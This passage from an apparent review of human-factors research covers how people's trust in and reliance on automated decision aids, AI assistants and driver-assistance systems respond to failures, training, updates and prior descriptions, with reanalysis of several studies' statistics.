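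The researchers then divided the students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. Every group then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. All the students believed that the session would last for five half-hour blocks, so they could not guess that the end was near and become more careful. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had looked at and seen.

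| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An early failure cut the rate of commission errors to less than a quarter. But only 11 people made the error, and the result is fragile. Manzey and colleagues report a significance level below 0.03 from a chi-square test, an approximation that works less well with small numbers. Fisher's exact test on the same figures gives 0.049. If one of the nine students had caught the mistake, it would give 0.09, and the effect would not be significant by the usual standard.

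The difference also comes almost entirely from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, three students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, as did two who had. The protection may wear off as the aid keeps working, which would be a problem for training because a good aid may work for months between failures. The difference between the two rows could also be due to chance, and groups of 22 are too small to tell which explanation is right.

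The data on checking suggest that the protection does not wear off. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, so they skipped about a third as many. The gap did not shrink significantly over the two hours. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the early failure had a lasting effect on behaviour and that this made errors less likely.

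Their figures support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The checking scores come only from the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, and in those groups the early failure made almost no difference to errors. It did make a difference in the groups that worked with the aid for half an hour, but nobody has published a comparison of how thoroughly those groups checked. It remains plausible that more checking prevents errors, but this experiment does not show that the groups that checked more made fewer errors.

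Trust, by contrast, recovered slowly from the early failure, and until the final failure it stayed below that of the group that had seen only successes. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. The plain Beta model predicts this smaller drop without treating first failures differently. The plant operator's estimate falls by 0.30 after a failure on first use, but a second failure after 20 successes lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91.

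The two 2012 experiments give an idea of how much results vary for reasons other than seeing an early failure. In the earlier experiment, five of 14 students (36%) followed the first wrong diagnosis from the fully automated version of the aid, after 18 correct ones. In the later experiment, three of 22 (14%) did so after 20 correct ones, although the students, the aid and the warning were much alike. That difference is larger than the one between students who had and had not seen an early failure.

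### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Training people to check an aid works only if they notice a contradiction when they see one. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. According to the logs, the students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others spent no longer than usual.

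Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were checking the aid's diagnosis without taking in what they saw, and used questions at the end of the second experiment to test this. Of the 11 students who made the error, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four of these could not correctly say what the readings had shown. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have confirmed the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been well below normal. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

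The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. The students may instead have seen the low flow but remembered a normal one because they had just accepted a diagnosis that implied it. They were questioned after the decision, so their answers cannot show which explanation is right. The unchanged viewing times in the first experiment favour inattention, since someone who had noticed a contradiction and explained it away would probably have taken longer.

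Bahner and colleagues found fewer such cases. In their experiment, about 80% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it incompletely. Those who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who did not. Nearly all the students in the 2012 experiments checked thoroughly, so inattention made up a larger share of what could still go wrong. An instructor who gets trainees to open every reading will have dealt with incomplete checking but may not notice inattention, because the log looks much the same whether or not trainees pay attention to what they open.

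### Trust after every single result

The Berlin researchers asked for trust ratings every half hour, which is too rarely to show the effect of one diagnosis. Yang and colleagues asked after every trial of their picture-recognition experiment. The participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each trial they chose the familiar picture from a pair and rated their confidence. They then received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. Nobody told them how often the aid was wrong.

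A failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, even though failures were common, up to 12 in 40 trials. Lee and Moray had staged two faults in 60 trials, and Manzey and colleagues one or two failures in a session, so people in those experiments might have reacted strongly because a rare event surprised them. The size of the reaction did not depend significantly on whether the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues averaged each person's reactions over the whole session, so their results do not show whether the first failure lowered trust more than the tenth.

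Changes in trust also depended on people's own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points (on a scale from 0 to 100) when it led someone to correct a wrong answer, and by 1.2 points when the person had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when people abandoned a correct answer for it, and by 4.2 points when their own answer had also been wrong, though the difference between these two drops was not quite significant. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and count it among the biases that make trust only partly rational.

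A careful learner would make the same judgement, though it seems harsh. A picture that someone recognizes without help is probably easy, and even a poor aid gets easy pictures right. The aid's success is therefore better evidence of skill on a picture the person got wrong, and its failure is better evidence of a lack of skill on a picture the person got right. The outcome bias in the same data is harder to defend. People lost more trust in the aid when they had followed its mistake than when they had resisted it, even though they were probably more likely to follow it on difficult pictures, where a mistake is more forgivable.

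People kept following the aid even after seeing it fail repeatedly. Sixty-three of the 75 participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation at least once. These are commission errors, but they should not all be attributed to automation bias, because the participants had no way to check the advice. They had only a faint memory of a picture and advice that was usually right, and following the advice may then be the best policy even for somebody who knows exactly how often it fails. The Berlin students could look up the answer, so after seeing a failure they could learn to check the aid's advice. People who cannot look up the answer can learn, at most, how far to trust the aid overall.

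### Whether an early error does more harm

If first impressions affect trust especially strongly, an early error should do more lasting damage than the same error made later. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this at Eindhoven University of Technology in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. They asked 208 people to assess 14 legal cases, each once before and once after seeing an algorithm's advice, and measured reliance by how far the advice changed people's answers. The algorithm made an error either early or late. Trust fell significantly after the error in both conditions, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after the early error, and it also recovered.

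Kahr and colleagues think that a period of good performance builds up trust that makes people more tolerant of an error. The plain Beta model gives the same pattern. In the plant example, a failure on first use lowers the operator's estimate from 0.90 to 0.60, below her own accuracy of 0.75, so she has reason to stop following the aid. After ten correct diagnoses, the same failure lowers her estimate only from 0.98 to 0.91, so she still has good reason to follow it. Even after the early failure, two correct diagnoses raise her estimate to 0.76, which is enough for her to follow the aid again. Early errors lower her estimate more in this model only because she has seen few other diagnoses.

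*When Algorithms Err* (2023) is harder to reconcile with simple counting. In its two experiments, an early error substantially and persistently reduced reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. A true first-impression effect would produce a lasting gap like this between people who had seen the same number of errors, but the gap could also arise because people who give up on an algorithm early pay less attention to how well it does afterwards. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer made a significant difference. This suggests that how people have to use the advice matters as much as the memory of a bad start, perhaps because people who can follow an algorithm partly are less inclined to drop it altogether.

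Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), takes a position between these two. It combines the legal experiment with four other studies, including one that followed people through four sessions over two weeks. Kahr concludes that some first experiences anchor behaviour and hinder calibration, but that the resulting overreliance or underreliance is temporary. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got used to a system, which Kahr notes is not always appropriate.

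Other experiments have found that late errors harm trust more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators working with an image classifier. Each person saw 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or one in between. The timing and severity of the error both affected trust, and Freel and colleagues warn that designers could inflate trust by arranging a system's outputs so that the last ones are correct.

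The participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. Those who saw the error at the end rated their trust straight after it, while those who saw it at the start had 13 correct classifications over which to recover their trust. Lee and Moray's equation, like any model in which the effect of old failures fades, therefore predicts lower ratings after a late error. The experiment was not a fair test because no run of correct classifications followed the late error.

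The same problem may explain some of the disagreement that Freel and colleagues found among earlier experiments with robots. In one, trust measured after the experiment was lower if the robot had failed at the end than if it had failed early or midway. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors damaged trust more when they came at the start. Like the first, a small student experiment presented by the Berlin University Alliance in 2025 found higher ratings of trustworthiness after an early error than after a late one, but it found no difference in how far people followed the advice. This result deserves little weight because the students wondered whether many participants had noticed the errors.

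Much of the conflict thus stems from differences in when and what researchers measure. Right after an error, people with little other experience of the system change their behavior more. At the end of a session, a late error has more influence because it is more recent. The evidence that a bad start does lasting harm, even after later successes have had time to count, comes mainly from *When Algorithms Err*, and Kahr and colleagues found recovery where its results would imply none. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when disappointed users can stop using the aid for a month.

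### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Manzey had already co-written both of the 2008 training studies, in which failures during training made people check or monitor more. So either he saw no contradiction, or he thought the effects were too small to count as prevention.

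The Berlin results support what the review found about instructions. The researchers told every participant to check the diagnoses, but 43% still followed a wrong one in one experiment and 74% did in another. Telling people to check may help, but it does not prevent the error.

Practice with an aid that never fails is unlikely to help people notice its faults, because it mostly gives them more reasons to trust it. The students whom Bahner and colleagues trained without failures had as much practice as the others, yet 80% of them overlooked the first fault that came without an alarm.

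Training that includes failures can reduce errors, although it does not eliminate them. About 18% of the students trained with missed alarms still overlooked a fault, and two of the 44 who had seen an early false diagnosis still accepted the next one. The review is therefore right if "prevented" means that nobody makes the error any more, but that is not a reason to skip such training. Omission errors at the first missed alarm fell from 80% to 18%, which is strong evidence even from a small experiment. The fall in commission errors from 20.4% to 4.5% is much weaker evidence, for the reasons given above. By 2012, Manzey and colleagues themselves wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

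It would be fairer to claim that training reduces automation bias for at least a few hours, for the kinds of failure it includes. Sauer and colleagues' results suggest that people still apply the lesson too narrowly after a week. More checking will not remove the problem entirely, since some students looked at contradicting readings without taking them in.

It is less clear whether the trained students' trust was better calibrated than whether they made fewer errors. Manzey and colleagues' checking score counts only necessary readings and stops at 100%, so it cannot measure excessive checking. Diagnosis time is a better guide to that. Students who had seen the early failure took no longer over a diagnosis than the others, so their extra checks seem to have taken little time.

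A trainer would also have to decide how often the aid should fail in practice sessions. Bahner and colleagues let it overlook two faults in ten, close to the rate in their test (two in 14). An aid in a real plant may overlook one in 500. If the plant operator starts with a weak expectation of 0.90 and then sees two failures in ten trials, her estimate under the plain Beta model is 0.82, far too low for such an aid. Staging failures at the true rate would take thousands of trials, and she might still not see enough failures to learn what they look like. She needs to learn that a certain failure can happen and how to spot it, without concluding that it happens often. The Berlin experiments do not show whether people can learn this, since none of them compared different failure rates in training.

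## Experiments on systems whose performance changes or differs by task

Training teaches people about a system as it is at the time. By the time the plant operator has learned how much to rely on her aid, the vendor may have updated it, a worn sensor may be sending less accurate readings, or her employer may want her to use the same software for a different task. In most of the experiments described so far, the system's true reliability stayed the same, so people only had to learn what it was. When reliability changes, they also have to notice that what they learned is out of date.

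### Familiarity slows changes in trust

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, asked 21 people, mostly university students, to act as quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A simulated monitor lit a red bulb when it classified a glass as faulty, and the participant then passed the glass or examined it. Participants saw the glass only after deciding, so the bulb was their only evidence. They judged 30 glasses with each of four monitors and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every glass. The first monitor made no mistakes. The other three, which came in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

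Trust in the three imperfect monitors started at about the same level, then diverged and settled after roughly 20 to 26 glasses. The final levels closely followed the monitors' accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell by an average of 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two in a row and 0.58 after three. Five successes in a row raised it by only about 0.2.

The longer someone had used a monitor, the less a failure reduced their trust. Successes also had less effect after about the 18th glass. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust. The plain Beta model also predicts this pattern, which therefore needs no special psychological explanation.

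Inertia is useful if the system stays the same. An operator who has seen 100 diagnoses, 90 of them correct, has good reason not to change her mind over one mistake. But if an update lowers the aid's accuracy to 60%, her experience of those 100 diagnoses becomes misleading. Under the plain Beta model, with the same weak starting expectation as before, she would need about 102 more diagnoses before her estimate fell to 75%, her own accuracy. A colleague who had seen only ten diagnoses, nine of them correct, would need about 12.

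She could react faster by discounting old results. With the forgetting factor of 0.85, her estimate would typically fall below 0.75 after about five diagnoses. But two mistakes in a row would also lower it from 0.90 to 0.65, and an aid that is still 90% accurate makes two mistakes in a row about once in every 110 diagnoses. If she were told when the software changed, she could keep her old evidence until the update and discount it afterwards.

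Once trust had settled, it correlated strongly with how consistently people followed the bulb (between 0.76 and 0.92 for the imperfect monitors). As people's trust in the 70% monitor declined, it became better calibrated, but they also overruled the monitor more often. This hurt their decisions because, with no other evidence to use, they had on average only a 30% chance of being right when they overruled it.

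### Reliability that rises or falls

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have run several experiments in which an automated aid's reliability changed step by step. Participants decided whether an image of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange, and the aid recommended an answer. The task was hard because the true ratio was 51 to 49. Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials and rated their trust every ten trials. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) added a direct measure of reliance. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told participants the right answer after every trial.

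| Experiment | People | Aid's reliability, block by block | Feedback | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 98 | 50% to 100% in steps of 10, or the reverse | None | Fell in both groups |
| Follow-up | 49 | 70%, 80%, 90%, then 100% three times | None | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off |
| Holland and colleagues | 80 | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | None | Did not change |
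| Holland and Neyedli | 80 | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | Every trial | Did not change, but was higher in the group that started at 100% |

In the first experiment, trust in the improving aid kept falling even after the aid became perfectly accurate. The researchers had told participants that its accuracy might vary from place to place, so they had some reason to watch for a change. Dalhousie University attributes the result to the early trials, when the aid was no more accurate than chance. Participants probably learned to disregard it and stopped checking whether it had improved, and they received no feedback that would have corrected them.

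Even people who kept checking would have had trouble seeing the improvement, because they could only compare the advice with their own uncertain judgement. Someone who is right 70% of the time will disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of trials. If she takes each disagreement as the aid's mistake, the aid will look 70% reliable.

Trust did rise in the follow-up, where the aid started at 70% accuracy. But participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even in the last three blocks, when always following the aid would have made every answer correct. In the first experiment, people with the improving aid gave more correct answers over time while reporting less trust in it. Measuring only trust would have misled researchers about how well either group was using the aid.

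Holland and colleagues measured reliance by asking people for an answer before and after the advice and counting how often they switched when the aid disagreed with them. They recruited 139 people online and excluded 59 who did little better than chance on their own. Switching became slightly more common as the aid improved and slightly less common as it got worse. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change with reliability while trust stays the same.

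Another possible explanation for the switching is that people already doubted their own answers. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person's answer is always wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. They may therefore switch more often with a good aid without having noticed that it has improved.

Participants' final accuracy also followed the aid's reliability, but this is weak evidence that they adapted. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time alone switches to the aid's answer in a random 40% of disagreements, however reliable the aid is. Her final accuracy will still rise from 62% to 82% as the aid's reliability rises from 50% to 100%.

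Feedback should have made it much easier to notice the changes, yet Holland and Neyedli again found that trust did not follow reliability. Participants whose aid started at 100% reliability trusted it more throughout the experiment than those whose aid started at 50%. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people with a good first impression became less critical and missed the decline. They also suggest that feedback may have stabilized trust, since trust had fallen in the first experiment. Accuracy followed the aid's reliability more closely in the group that started with the perfect aid, which would fit a lasting first impression if that group relied on the aid more.

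This result challenges the models of trust compared earlier. By the end, each group had seen 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones, and none of those models predicts more trust in the aid that started well.

However, the evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks. The reported test has 452 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent data it assumes, but a comparison of two groups totalling 80 people would normally have 78. The analysis seems to have counted each person's six blocks as independent data. If ratings were almost the same from block to block, a correct test would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence. Holland and colleagues also found no difference in trust between their two groups, though they gave participants no feedback.

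Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether people notice a temporary decline in the accuracy of advice. The 131 participants, some in a laboratory and some online, classified 216 images. They either sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out or distinguished real pictures from AI-generated ones. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% in the next three, and returned to 90% for three more. Participants' performance was equivalent to about 84% correct in the good blocks and 75% in the bad ones, assuming they did not favour either answer. The results show slightly lower trust after the bad blocks, although the abstract describes a rise.

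Peters and Scharlau expected participants to be better at rejecting wrong advice after seeing so much of it, but performance afterwards was the same as before. Over the whole session, participants accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Unlike the Berlin students, they had no readings to check, and knowing that the aid made mistakes did not help them recognize fake photographs.

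In all these experiments, people used the aid in a single session. The Eindhoven experiment in Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, had four sessions over two weeks. Participants used AI advice to plan deliveries, a task modelled on real logistics work. The experiment examined the effects of changes in the AI's performance, how the AI was presented and how uncertain the task was. From all five studies in the thesis, Kahr concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time, and that people do not always adapt well when performance changes. Kahr sees such problems as temporary, a more encouraging view than the Dalhousie results suggest. The Dalhousie participants may have needed more time, or a break between sessions that prompted them to reassess the aid.

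### One assistant, several tasks

A system can also seem to change when the user moves to a different task. An AI assistant with a single interface may be much better at some tasks, such as editing text, answering questions or planning journeys, than at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how experience with one task affects expectations of the next. Their 240 online participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied.

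Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be correct. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and gave a new estimate. Disappointed users therefore kept learning about the AI even when they refused to use it.

People carried some of their expectations from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of accuracy was ten points higher than another person's at the end of one task began the next about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis.

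Part of this link could come from people who rate every AI highly. Biswas and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, and controlling for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking hardly changed the result. The order of the tasks gives better evidence because it was random. When the analysis left out people's beliefs, the AI's measured accuracy on the previous task predicted their expectations for the next one. Once beliefs were included, measured accuracy added nothing to the prediction, so past performance seems to have affected expectations by shaping those beliefs.

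Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict. If the same company built the system for both tasks, success at one is some evidence about the other, and a careful learner would carry over part of her belief. Relying on that evidence is a mistake when abilities differ as much as they did here. With real assistants, how much belief to carry over depends on how closely performance on different tasks is related, which a user who has tried only one task cannot know.

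Unlike Biswas and colleagues' participants, the Berlin students did not carry over their experience from one task to another: seeing missed alarms in training did not make them more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. The students had also seen eight correct diagnoses, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants gave their first estimate before seeing the AI attempt the new task. Experience with one task probably affects trust in another most when people have not yet seen how the system performs on the second.

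Distrust can also spread between separate systems. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that harmful behaviour by one AI reduced trust in AI systems generally, and that distrust spread more strongly among AIs than among human agents.

### Slow learning within a task

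Direct evidence corrected participants' beliefs, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark for each person by asking what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. These answers show how firmly the person holds the initial belief, which the Beta model represents as a + b. If a belief of 0.60 has a strength of 4, one failure should lower it by 0.60/5, or 0.12, to 0.48. On average, participants moved only about half as far as their benchmark implied, which here would leave the belief at 0.54.

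Errors of this size add up. Suppose someone starts the grammar task with a belief of 0.70 and a strength of 4, as before, and the AI gets three of ten sentences right. The plain Beta model would lower her belief to 0.41. If she lowers it by only half as much, she will still expect the AI to be right about 55% of the time, although its true accuracy is 30%.

The figure of one half may understate how quickly people update their expectations. It depends on answers to two hypothetical questions, and many participants gave answers that made no sense, such as expecting more of the AI after a failure than after a success. The strictest analysis, which removed such answers, gave an estimate of 0.52 from 3,430 updates. Looser exclusion rules gave 0.47 to 0.49, so the choice of rule mattered little. But random error in the remaining answers would push the estimate towards zero. People may also overestimate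 how strongly they would react to a single result.

Participants' reliance followed their beliefs about the AI. In an analysis that included both belief and self-confidence, a 50-point rise in belief multiplied the odds of letting the AI answer by about 2.6, while a 50-point rise in self-confidence roughly halved them. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reliance depends more on what people believe than on how accurate the AI is. This is unsurprising, since users can respond to accuracy only through what they see and believe.

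People still relied on the AI roughly in line with its accuracy, handing over more often in the travel and picture tasks than in the grammar task, where it was worst. However, each task had only one accuracy level, so the difference could be due to the nature of the task rather than the AI's accuracy. The grammar assistant was also unusually bad. Participants had to judge sentences as correct or incorrect, and it did worse than random guessing would have.

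### Updates that break what users have learned

An update can make a system more accurate on average and still lead to worse decisions. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) introduces research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, and argues that developers update models without considering how people have learned to trust and use them. The researchers call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. Their experiments showed that a more accurate AI could make the human and AI perform worse together, because it made new errors where people had learned to follow it. They also found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

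*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) cites a 2018 news report of the problem outside the laboratory, where Tesla's remote software updates were confusing some owners.

The plant operator's aid shows how this can happen. As before, 80 of every 100 faults are common and 20 are rare, and the old aid diagnoses 95% of the common ones and 70% of the rare ones correctly. The operator has learned to follow it on common faults and to diagnose rare ones herself, which she does correctly 75% of the time. An update then raises the aid's accuracy on rare faults to 95% but lowers it to 60% on the ten common faults that occur during start-up.

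| Correct diagnoses per 100 faults | Old aid alone | New aid alone | Operator with old aid | Operator with new aid, old habits | Operator with new aid, new habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 common faults in normal running | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| 10 common faults during start-up | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 20 rare faults | 14 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 90 | 91.5 | 91 | 87.5 | 93 |

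The aid improves from 90 to 91.5, but the operator's results fall from 91 to 87.5. She still follows it on start-up faults, where it has become worse than she is, and rejects its advice on rare faults, where it has become much better. If she learned its new strengths and weaknesses, she would get 93 right, more than her original 91.

Relearning could take a long time. Suppose she has seen 30 start-up faults with the old aid and expects it to be right on 95% of such faults. Under the plain Beta model, she would need to see about 40 more start-up faults before her estimate fell to her own accuracy. Only one fault in ten occurs during start-up, so this would take about 400 faults of all kinds. It would take longer if she updated at half that speed, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did. An operator who kept only an overall impression of the aid would never discover the problem, because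 its average accuracy has risen.

Bansal and colleagues propose a different way of retraining that adds a penalty for new errors, meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat. In the plant, the vendor might get a version that still handles start-up faults as well as before, but improves only from 70% to 75% on rare ones. That version scores 91, half a point below the other update. The operator would still get 91 right with her old habits, so this version would serve her better until she had time to relearn. For a new operator without those habits, the more accurate version could be the better choice.

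Language models make compatibility harder to judge, because one update can make an assistant better at some tasks and worse at others. Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that users would wrongly extend their trust from the improved tasks to the others. If an update improved grammar checking so much that a user's belief in it rose from 50% to 90%, she might expect about 12 points more accuracy from her first travel plan than she otherwise would, even if the update had made travel planning worse. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing reliability separately for each kind of task. The plant operator similarly needs to see the aid's reliability for each type of fault, since release notes that reported only its overall accuracy would give her a reason to trust it more during start-up.

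## Experiments on what people are told before first use

Unlike people who read release notes for a system they already use, a new user has no experience to compare a description with. Before the plant operator's first shift with her aid, the vendor has to decide whether to tell her that it sometimes reports a pump fault when the real problem is a stuck valve. The warning might make her reluctant to use a good aid, or it might help her lose less trust in the aid when it makes that mistake. Psychologists have studied this choice by describing the same machine differently to different people.

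### Three descriptions of one cruise control

Adaptive cruise control's sensors have limits, so the driver sometimes has to step in. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Matthias Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, reports an experiment he ran with Josef Krems on what to tell new users about those limits. Drivers were split into three matched groups of 17, and each group read a different description of the system. One description was correct, another was idealized and left out the problems drivers would meet, and the third added warnings about problems that never occurred. All 51 drivers then used the same cruise control on the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

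The drivers also did a visual side task throughout each drive. Beggiato counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will skip the task and watch the road.

| Description | Reported trust and acceptance | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grew steadily | Rose when a known problem was likely |
| Real problems left out | Slightly higher at first, then fell steadily without recovering | Rose only after drivers had met a problem once |
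| Invented problems added | Lower at first, then grew steadily | Lapsed by the second drive where the invented problems were concerned |

Drivers given the idealized description soon learned where the system failed. Their mental models moved closer to those of the correctly informed group, and on later drives they put the side task down in the right places, but they kept losing trust. They seem to have learned what they needed to know from an early failure that nobody had mentioned, and to have become less willing to use the system as a result.

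The drivers who began with the most trust saw the same performance as everyone else and ended with the least, which is close to the reversal that would distinguish disappointment from simple counting. A counting model cannot produce this result if every driver counts the same events as failures, but drivers may have counted differently. Suppose the cruise control can handle 20 situations and cannot handle two, and that a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success. From a weak starting estimate of 0.90, a driver who counts both problems as failures ends at 0.81, while a driver who regards them as known limits of the system counts no failures and ends at 0.99. The correct description may therefore have worked by changing what drivers regarded as a failure. If disappointment and pleasant surprise fully explained the result, the drivers who had read too many warnings should have ended with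 more trust than the correctly informed group, but Beggiato reports only that their disadvantage disappeared.

Warnings about problems that never occurred faded from the drivers' mental models. Forgetting these warnings was correct, because they were false. It was also reasonable, because everyone drove the same route three times, so a problem that did not occur on the first drive was unlikely to occur later. On real roads, a few drives without a problem are much weaker evidence. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is true, and that a true warning would concern a problem that occurs on one drive in 50. After three drives without the problem, she should still put the chance at 48%. If she instead forgets every warning about a problem she has not encountered, she will lose true warnings along with false ones, as happened in the road study of cruise control described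 earlier.

Beggiato recommends telling users about every potential problem and reminding them periodically, for instance on the car's display. The experiment supports telling users about every problem, since even excessive warnings did no lasting harm to trust or acceptance. However, it included only one description with extra warnings, and a manual with dozens of them might have a different effect. The experiment did not test reminders.

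### Preparing drivers to take back control

Some automated cars let the driver look away from the road on the motorway, and give a signal called a takeover request when the driver has to resume control. In one simulator experiment, researchers compared four groups of drivers: one had no familiarization with these requests, one received a description of them, one practised responding to them, and one had both the description and the practice. Each driver then faced two situations that required a takeover.

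Familiarization improved performance more in the first takeover than in the second. By the second, even drivers with no preparation had experienced one request, much as the Berlin students who had overlooked one missed alarm were alert to the next. In most takeover experiments, participants have their first request in a practice session before measurement begins, so the results may overstate how prepared new owners are.

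Drivers with no familiarization, however, reported the most trust both before and after the drive, although trust rose in all four groups. A manufacturer that judged its training by trust ratings would conclude that customers were better off without it. The prepared drivers' lower trust may have been better calibrated, since they knew about a limit that the others had not yet discovered. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not compare drivers' trust with how well the car performed.

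In a second simulator experiment, 40 drivers received an introduction written either to raise or to lower their trust in a car of this kind, then spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway. At one point they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. Drivers whose introduction had raised their trust spent less time looking at the road and took about 1.2 seconds longer to take over. Six of them hit the obstacle, and none of the other drivers did. If each group had 20 drivers, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 50.

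The only dangerous situation in that experiment was one that the car could not handle, so the test penalized drivers for trusting the car too much but hardly for trusting it too little. The same discouraging introduction could have done harm in a test where the car was the better driver and needless takeovers caused accidents.

### A malfunction with and without an explanation

Takeover requests are part of a car's normal design, but two further simulator experiments examined a malfunction, in which the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The participants, mostly young adults, rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of several automated overtaking manoeuvres. All 31 participants in the first experiment had seen one such stop in practice without learning the reason for it. Of the 47 participants in the second, some had neither practice nor explanation.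 Others had seen a practice stop and learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors.

| Preparation of those who met the malfunction | People | Trust before | Straight after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| None | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice and explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

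Trust recovered within one manoeuvre, and by the end of the drive people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. Among Beggiato's badly informed drivers, by contrast, trust declined steadily. But the cruise control's problems recurred on every drive, whereas the malfunction happened once and did no harm, and the car signalled that something was wrong.

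The researchers concluded that advance information prevents the temporary loss of trust, because trust dropped significantly in the group without it but not in the group with it. That comparison is misleading, because one drop can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two don't reliably differ. A direct test of the difference, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, gives a p-value of about 0.14. The advance information may well have helped, but groups of 11 and 12 are too small to establish that.

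In the table, people who had practised without an explanation lost at least as much trust as people who had received neither. If the preparation reduced the loss of trust, then, the explanation was probably responsible. This is only a hint, because it comes from comparing two separate experiments in which the participants also had different side tasks.

Information about malfunctions did not significantly lower trust before the drive. Average trust was 5.19 with the information and 5.33 without it, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include a drop of 0.7 points, so the result does not contradict the experiment on takeover requests, where familiarization did lower trust. Neither malfunction experiment reported whether informed people watched the road more or responded better, so they provide evidence about acceptance but not about performance.

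In the first experiment, trust also fell after takeover requests. It recovered after the first request but kept falling after the second until the final rating. It fell from 5.72 to 5.02 among people who had experienced no malfunction, and from 5.99 to 5.50 among those who had. Only one more stretch of automated driving followed the second request, so it is unknown whether trust would have recovered again.

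### Aids that people expect to be good

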